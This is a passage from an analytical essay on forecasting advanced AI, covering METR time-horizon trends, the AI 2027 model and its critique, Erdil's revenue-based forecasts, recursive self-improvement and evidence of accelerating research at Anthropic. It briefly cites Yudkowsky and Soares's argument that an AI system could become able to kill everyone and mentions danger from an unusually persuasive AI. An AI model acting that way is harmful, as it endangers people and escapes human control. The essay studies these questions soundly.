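Part of the remaining gap may come from tasks that no one could complete, an objection Naam also discusses. Suppose 15% of a company's requests are impossible, perhaps because the data are missing or the idea is wrong. A system must then succeed on 94% of the possible requests to succeed on 80% of them all. In the earlier table, that reduces the 80% horizon from 24 minutes to 5. If more than a fifth of the requests were impossible, no system would have an 80% horizon. METR avoids most impossible tasks by checking them first, which a real employer cannot do.

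The gap is smaller at a 50% success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the source of its internal data, estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This suggests a 50% horizon of two to three hours. A working week is 13 to 20 times as long.

AI models also did poorly on METR's tests of judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the models' evaluation designs useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its index.

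These results show that an AI system with a time horizon of a week cannot necessarily replace someone for a week, and METR has never claimed that it can. METR's website lists three reasons why even an eight-hour horizon would not automate all jobs, including that most jobs involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score. The results do not settle whether the trend is a poor guide to real work, because a forecast depends on how fast performance is improving as well as on its present level.

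### Different levels, similar slopes

Becker, writing as joelbkr, proposes as a starting assumption that AI abilities differ greatly in level but improve at similar rates, so their trends would be parallel lines on a logarithmic scale. Becker doesn't think this is literally true, but expects even writing quality and research taste to improve about as fast as other abilities, doubling every three to seven months.

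If this is right, Naam's gap would delay the progress forecast from METR's line without invalidating the forecast. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so real work would be 18 months behind the benchmark at the recent pace of doubling, or three years behind at the old one.

The support comes mostly from comparing tests. Becker's colleagues Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng measured horizons in several fields and found similar growth, though AI was much worse at operating a computer by looking at the screen. METR also rated its longer tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the system works. AI did worse on the messier half but improved about as quickly as on the other half. But even the messier tasks had automatic scoring, so this is only limited evidence that the result applies to ordinary work.

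Naam's data count directly against the assumption. At 80% success, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implied, so the gap between them widened. But OpenAI's agents also went from 23% success on two-to-four-hour tasks in March to 46% in October. If success falls with length as steeply as in the earlier table, that rise corresponds to a 3.4-fold longer horizon in seven months, or a doubling about every four months, close to METR's pace. Both results could hold if a large share of the tasks were impossible, because that would hold back the 80% horizon while the 50% horizon grew. Employees may also have handed over harder work as the models improved, in which case the measurements understate progress.

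A time horizon means little where long tasks are no harder for AI than short ones, and this may be the case in some fields. Kwa and Cheng found that for questions about videos, how long a question took humans hardly predicted whether AI would succeed. Nguyen and Fithian cite a study by Mertens and colleagues with a similar result for a broad range of paid work.

Judgment is even harder to measure. METR's reviewers rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models were "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These ratings show progress, but two verbal grades aren't enough to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish. Equal slopes is therefore a reasonable guess for work that resembles METR's tasks, but there is little evidence for it in work that depends on judgment.

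### Why the line is straight

A steady doubling of the time horizon could mean that the risk of a fatal mistake is steadily halving across successive AI systems. Suppose a system runs the same risk of such a mistake in every minute's worth of human work. Its chance of finishing a task then falls exponentially with the task's length, and its 50% horizon is 0.69 divided by the risk per minute, so halving the risk doubles the horizon. METR's examination of failed attempts fits this explanation. An early GPT-4 model kept repeating an action that did not work in 12 of 31 failures, compared with 2 of 32 for o1.

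The model is incomplete. It implies that the 80% horizon is about three times shorter than the 50% horizon, but METR found that it is four to six times shorter, so some tasks must be harder than others of the same length. The model also doesn't explain why companies would halve the risk on a regular schedule, so it can't be used to predict when they will stop.

Growth in computing power would be a reason to extrapolate the trend in AI time horizons. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model ties the time horizon to computing power and predicts that its growth will slow from about 2028, but the model doesn't fit the recent faster growth well.

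Reinforcement learning is the usual explanation for that pace. *METR time horizons now 10x year* expects progress to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. When reinforcement learning takes 1% of a training budget, a company can increase it tenfold and spend only 9% more in total. When it takes half, the same increase makes the whole budget 5.5 times as large. This explanation implies that growth will slow but continue. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026.

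Becker is sceptical that reinforcement learning made AI progress faster in general. The measured pace may have risen because METR's tasks increasingly resemble the ones companies train on, in which case the gains are real but cover an increasingly narrow part of what people do. The harder tasks may also favour AI, since some of them let the system check its score without limit. In either case, the trend line could stay straight for years while progress on ordinary work was slower, and it would bend when METR changed the tasks. METR changed them in November and the horizon kept growing quickly, which is some evidence against the narrowest version of this idea.

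With so few data points, chance could also explain a period of faster progress, but Becker notes that this becomes less plausible as new models continue the faster trend.

Becker also considers what would follow if reinforcement learning had raised the pace. Pretraining would improve all abilities together, perhaps doubling time horizons every six months, and companies would add further progress in the fields they chose to train for. So far they have concentrated on software and AI research, which are also the fields METR measures. If they shifted to other fields, METR's trend could slow to the general pace even though no technical limit had been reached.

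## From a trend line to a date for advanced AI

If METR's trend continues, a forecaster can say when AI systems will reach a given time horizon. People who ask when advanced AI will arrive usually mean something else, such as AI that can replace an AI company's researchers. To date a milestone like that, the forecaster must also assume that AI systems will reach it when their time horizon reaches some known length.

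### The waiting-time formula

Let H be the present time horizon, T its doubling time, and H* the horizon that corresponds to the milestone. Then

waiting time = T × log₂(H*/H)

The logarithm is the number of doublings remaining. The best systems now have a horizon of about 40 hours. That horizon has recently doubled every 3.6 months, compared with every 7 months in the older long-run trend. The formula gives these dates, counting from November 2026.

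| Target | Doublings left | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 2.1 | 7 months, mid-2027 | 14 months, early 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | 20 months, mid-2028 | 39 months, early 2030 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 9.0 | 32 months, mid-2029 | 63 months, early 2032 |

A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, so a forecaster who sets the target ten times too low will predict a date one year too early at the recent pace and about two years too early at the old one.

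Errors in estimating the current horizon matter in the same way. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's tasks, the horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are easy to check, and two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random inside AI companies. The horizon is therefore 40 to 60 times longer on the first kind of task than on the second, a difference of about 20 months of progress at the recent pace.

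These errors shift the forecast date only slightly while growth is fast, but they shift it more if growth slows. Whitfill and colleagues' model gives a doubling time of fourteen months if growth in computing power slows, and a tenfold error would then shift the date by almost four years.

### Whether the milestone lies on the line

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares do not accept the extra premise. They grant that a line that has been straight for years often stays straight for another year or two. But they argue that nobody knows how far up such a line an AI system becomes able to kill everyone, and that developers can find out only by running the system. The book therefore does not try to forecast a date.

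The formula limits the force of this objection. Suppose the dangerous abilities need a horizon of between one month and a thousand months. That range spans ten doublings, or three years at the recent pace. Such a forecast would be useless for planning a safety test, but a government could still use it to decide whether to prepare at all. The objection is much stronger if the dangerous abilities don't depend on the time horizon. For example, an AI system might become dangerous because it is unusually persuasive, and then the 40-hour figure wouldn't indicate how near the danger is.

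Some forecasters have set a target from outside the trend by estimating the computing power of the human brain. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁶ operations a second and used Moore's law to predict human-level AI in 2029. Erdil (2025) makes a similar estimate of 10¹⁵ in *What AI can currently do is not the story*. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so at Erdil's rate a person's learning up to the age of 30 takes roughly 10²⁴ operations. The largest AI training runs passed that figure around 2023 without producing human-level AI, which suggests that they lacked a good enough learning algorithm.

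Erdil therefore asked how much computing power it would take to find one. Developers had already used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations in total, and evolution found one using no more than about 10⁴⁵. If the required amount is equally likely to lie at any order of magnitude in between, a thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover three of the remaining 15 to 19 orders, giving a 16–20% chance of success. Erdil halved this to allow for mistakes in the model. When the target is this uncertain, a probability of reaching the milestone by a given year reflects the uncertainty better than a single date does.

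Erdil also warned that extrapolation suits tasks AI can already do a little but fails for tasks it can't do at all. A 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do, by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, left out programming and mathematics. Forecasters at the time had no trend to extend for either, so they would have missed what became the most important AI abilities.

### Erdil's case for longer timelines

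A month after that warning, Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, looked for a trend on which the milestone's position is known. The milestone was the full automation of remote work, meaning all work that people can do from home. No benchmark measures progress towards it, so Erdil used revenue. Americans earn about $7.4 trillion a year in jobs they could do from home, and Erdil put the worldwide figure at roughly $20 trillion. AI that did all this work might bring in about as much revenue.

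Nvidia's sales were the best available record of spending on AI. Extending their exponential growth gave a date for advanced AI seven or eight years away. But since early 2023, sales had risen by a roughly constant amount each quarter, so their growth rate was falling. A straight line would have taken centuries to reach $20 trillion, which Erdil considered far too pessimistic. Erdil preferred a forecast in which the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling. If the first of seven doublings takes a year, all seven take 26 years instead of seven. Erdil's median was about 20 years, with a 30% chance of ten or less.

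The main precedent was the internet. Internet companies' revenue doubled about every year in the 1990s, from less than $1 billion to $800 billion, but adjusted for inflation, it has doubled at most twice since 2000.

Erdil and those who expect AI sooner both extrapolate, but they choose different trends and disagree about whether growth will slow. Revenue has a clearer target than the time horizon does, but that target is uncertain. If AI did remote work for a tenth of present wages, it could automate all of it while earning only $2 trillion a year, a level reached more than three doublings earlier than if it earned present wages. Growth has not slowed everywhere. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, though the group expected this to slow. In a November 2026 debate hosted by the podcaster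 Dwarkesh Patel, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation, about five years earlier than his previous median.

### The *AI 2027* model

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to get a date from the time horizon. It describes month by month how AI might automate AI research and become superintelligent in 2027. Kokotajlo and his colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their median forecasts were somewhat later.

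A separate timelines model supported the story. Its milestone was the "superhuman coder", a system that could do the coding at an AI company roughly 30 times as fast and as cheaply as the company's engineers. The model reached it in two ways, one of which extended METR's trend as follows:

1. Start in 2025 with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of about 4.5 months.
2. Choose the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Eli Lifland chose ten years, and Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half.
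3. Choose a curve. The forecasters gave about 40% to an exponential and about 40% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.
4. Speed everything up to allow for AI's growing help with research, and add a few months for the system to become cheap.

The choice of curve in the third step matters a great deal. On the accelerating curve, n doublings take 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months, which never exceeds 45 months however large n becomes. The table leaves out the fourth step.

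| Required 80% horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Exponential | Accelerating curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| A month and a half | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| Ten years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| Infinite | no limit | never | 45 months |

In mid-2025 a pseudonymous computational physicist published a long critique of the model and its code. The critic pointed out that on the accelerating curve, the horizon becomes infinite on a date that doesn't depend on where it starts. Starting at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes would delay Lifland's ten-year target by only eight months. The 10% figure had a large effect on the result, but the model included no uncertainty about it and the write-up contained little justification for it.

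The forecasters had offered some arguments for acceleration. People may need to learn fewer new skills to go from one-month to two-month tasks than from one-day to two-day tasks. An AI system that could do everything people can do should also have no maximum task length, so its horizon would have to become infinite at some point. The critic replied that these arguments support some kind of accelerating curve, but not the forecasters' curve over countless others. Late on that curve, the horizon would grow from a thousand working years to ten thousand in about five weeks, and the critic asked what could cause that. Computing power, data and staff would barely change in five weeks, and AI's help with research was a separate part of the model.

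The critic also found that the model had undergone very little validation. Nobody had tested how well the curves predicted past data, and running the model backwards implied that progress had once been much slower than it really was. The forecasters had also published a graph showing new AI systems next to a simplified curve that the full model did not produce.

Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo thanked the critic, paid a $500 bounty for the mistakes and promised to correct them. Lifland apologised for the graph and agreed that having so many freely chosen parameters was a reason to distrust the forecast. But they still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility and challenged others to build a better model. They thought nobody could forecast this milestone from simple trend lines alone.

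That reply is reasonable, but if forecasters choose the target and the curve by judgment, the model's output mostly shows that their judgments are consistent with one another. It adds little independent support for the date.

The data since then have not settled which curve was better. The 80% horizon is now probably about 8 hours. Projected from March 2025, the exponential curve would have reached 5 hours by November 2026, and the accelerating curve 12 hours. After those 20 months the curves differ by only a little more than one doubling, but they give dates three years apart for a ten-year target.

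### How the forecasts moved

The model gave a median of December 2028 for the superhuman coder, but Lifland had already set his own median later, at 2030, to allow for unknown errors.

In December 2025 the group released a new model. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), its forecast for full automation of coding was three to five years later than the old model's, largely because the group assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the group now expected full automation of coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario with what had happened and found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this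 estimate to about 75%.

By spring the forecasts were moving earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

In August the group demoted the time horizon to one of three methods, because it was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. Its preferred measure was now coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the quantity that grows exponentially is the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20. The waiting time is then

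5 × log₂(19/1) = 21 months

which points to about May 2028.

Using uplift makes the target easier to choose but the present value harder to measure. Anthropic's employees estimated their own uplift at about 4, which would put the milestone in September 2027. A METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, and starting from that value would delay the milestone until spring 2030.

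The third method used revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people chose the parameters for every method, although they say they tried not to look at the results as they did so. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, thought the model's estimate of a nearly 90% chance of an automated coder by 2035 was too high and lowered it to 80%.

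### When AI research speeds itself up

The waiting-time formula treats the doubling time as fixed. But if AI systems do AI research, an increase in their time horizon can shorten the next doubling. Past growth would then be a poor guide to future growth unless forecasters could work out how strong this feedback is.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a condition for it. Let A be the efficiency of AI training methods, and hold the number of researchers and the amount of computing power fixed. When A rises by 1%, researchers' output of new improvements changes by φ percent, because earlier discoveries make later ones easier or harder to find. It rises by a further ψ percent because better methods produce more capable AI, which helps with research. The growth rate of A is then proportional to

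A^(φ + ψ − 1)

If φ + ψ is less than 1, the growth rate falls as A rises. If the sum equals 1, growth is exponential, and if it is greater than 1, the growth rate keeps rising. For example, if φ = 0.4 and ψ = 0.3, each doubling of A lowers the growth rate by 19%. If ψ is 0.8 instead, each doubling raises the growth rate by 15%, which makes the curve a hyperbola.

Fully automating research is therefore not enough for an intelligence explosion, contrary to what the mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965. If the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI researchers improve, progress still slows.

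Cunningham and colleagues estimate that growth would sustain itself if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain has been 9% per point since coding agents appeared, and that it is rising. The index currently rises 15 points a year. At that rate, a 9% gain per point makes research 3.6 times as productive each year, while the 15% threshold would make it about 8 times as productive.

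The feedback can also start strongly and then fade. Suppose training has two parts that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts that part's use to zero, training still needs half as much computing power as before. Progress would speed up for a while, and then the other part would limit it. Shortages of good data, human judgment or chips for experiments could have the same effect. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data from four AI companies to try to measure whether research labor can replace computing power, but two versions of their model gave conflicting answers. Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), in the shorter note also titled *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, conclude that the evidence for these bottlenecks is not overwhelming and that nobody can rule out a long and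 rapid acceleration.

### METR's eight-parameter model

Thomas Kwa of METR built a simpler version of the AI Futures Project's model, which has 33 parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight. Let S be the efficiency of AI software, C computing power, L human labor, and f the share of research tasks that AI can do. Then

growth rate of S = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ / S^β

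People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so human labor is twice as effective when AI does half the tasks and a hundred times as effective when AI does 99% of them. The exponents α and ζ determine how much labor and computing power matter. The term S^β accounts for progress slowing as improvements become harder to find.

If α = 0.2, which is within Kwa's ranges, going from 50% to 99% automation multiplies effective labor by 50 but speeds up research only 2.2-fold, because experiments still need chips. With ζ = 0.7, the assumed 2.6-fold yearly increase in computing power has a comparable effect, nearly doubling research output every year. In Kwa's simulations, software efficiency grows enormously but at a falling percentage rate. Even so, the median date by which AI does 99% of AI research in these simulations is 2032.

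In this model, the milestone premise is the link between f and capability. The share of automated tasks follows a sigmoid in the logarithm of S × C, and Kwa was unsure how steep it is. Going from 50% to 99% takes a thousandfold increase in S × C at the steepest end of the range and a 240-million-fold increase at the shallowest. At the model's starting pace of about 13-fold growth a year, those increases would take 2.7 and 7.5 years.

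Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. Kwa's own model is easier to check than its predecessors, and several of its assumptions are cautious. But Kwa could not test it on past data, because AI did hardly any AI research before 2025.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that AI could go on improving itself at an accelerating rate until it far exceeded human intelligence. He argues that growth very rarely accelerates for that long, so anyone who predicts it needs strong evidence, and he finds the existing arguments weak. He also argues that good ideas become harder to find, that the slowest part of a process limits the whole, and that hardware eventually meets physical limits.

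Thorstad's remaining objection is that better inputs often bring less than proportional gains in ability. In chess, for instance, exponential growth in computing power has produced roughly steady gains in rating points.

Whether progress in chess looks linear or exponential depends on the scale. Every 400 rating points multiply a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten, so steady gains in points are exponential gains in odds. To decide whether such gains would sustain acceleration, forecasters need to know how much the gains help with research, which ψ measures.

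Bottlenecks and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas are serious obstacles, and both METR's model and Cunningham and colleagues' condition allow for them. These obstacles most weaken forecasts of growth through many orders of magnitude. A one-year time horizon is fewer than six doublings away, so a short acceleration could be enough to reach it even if Thorstad is right about what happens later.

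### The evidence from Anthropic

The main new evidence about feedback is METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic, detailed in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Since October 2025, the company's scores on its own version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When models from all developers are included, the figure is 1.4.

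Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, based on these figures and METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. The increase in research labor needed for that speedup depends on the exponent for labor. With α = 0.2, AI would have to multiply research labor by 14, but with Tadepalli's exponent of 0.55, a factor of 2.6 is enough. METR's *Notes* summarises an argument by Kwa that coding agents make individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive, based on an eightfold rise in the code they add each day. If AI multiplies research labor by about that much, either labor matters more than Kwa's model assumes or AI's share of the acceleration is smaller than METR guessed, as Tadepalli calculated.

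Even a real 1.7-fold speed-up would not show that the process sustains itself. That depends on how the process grows with staff and chips held fixed, and Anthropic was adding both. A single increase in pace could also be one of the temporary spurts that Cunningham and colleagues describe. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, considers the opposite case, in which the acceleration compounds and a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

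The report changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts within days. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. The term means an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Now all the forecasters in the group think such an AI will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development.

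Lifland and colleagues extended Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks AI can do, which gave late 2027, and employees' estimates of their own uplift, which gave mid-2028. They also reran the analysis with their full model, keeping only the simulations in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. The median date in those simulations was February 2027. But even the most aggressive version of the model had put the chance of such a speed-up below 4%. The February date therefore comes from a small share of the simulations in a model that had just failed a test, and they say they don't yet know why it failed. The simpler extrapolations avoid this problem, but they still rely on a short record from one company, and METR's part of that record is based largely on evidence that isn't public.

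### Where the dates now differ

| Forecast | Milestone | Date | Premise that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI preferred to the best human researchers | probably 2027 | Recent acceleration at Anthropic is real and continues |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI able to do all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 | Automated research quickly leads to broad abilities |
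| METR's model, February 2026 | AI does 99% of AI research | median 2032 | Capability turns into automation at the assumed rate |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | median 2040 | Growth slows before AI has automated most of the economy |

The dates differ partly because they are for different milestones. AI could take over research at one company years before it did everyone's work. Yudkowsky and Soares have no row because they reject the milestone premise, so their refusal to give a date is compatible with any of these dates.

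Lifland and colleagues expect AI to automate research first and then use that automated research to gain the other abilities quickly. In a 2025 essay, Erdil disagreed. Erdil thought research was about as hard to automate as remote work in general, because real jobs are messy, and expected shortages of chips and data to keep software from improving itself for long. Erdil gave a 10% chance that within a decade algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months while the world's stock of computing power no more than doubled. A longer time horizon on METR's tasks would not settle the disagreement, since both views allow it.

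Kwa's date of 2032 predates the evidence from Anthropic and assumes that AI was doing between a quarter and a half of research tasks in January 2026. If AI was already speeding up the whole research process 1.7-fold by November, some of Kwa's parameters probably need to change. The most useful measurement would be how fast Anthropic's models improve over the next year compared with its growth in staff and chips. If progress outpaces that growth by a widening margin, Kwa's date is probably too late. If the margin stops widening, one of the bottlenecks Erdil expects is limiting the feedback.
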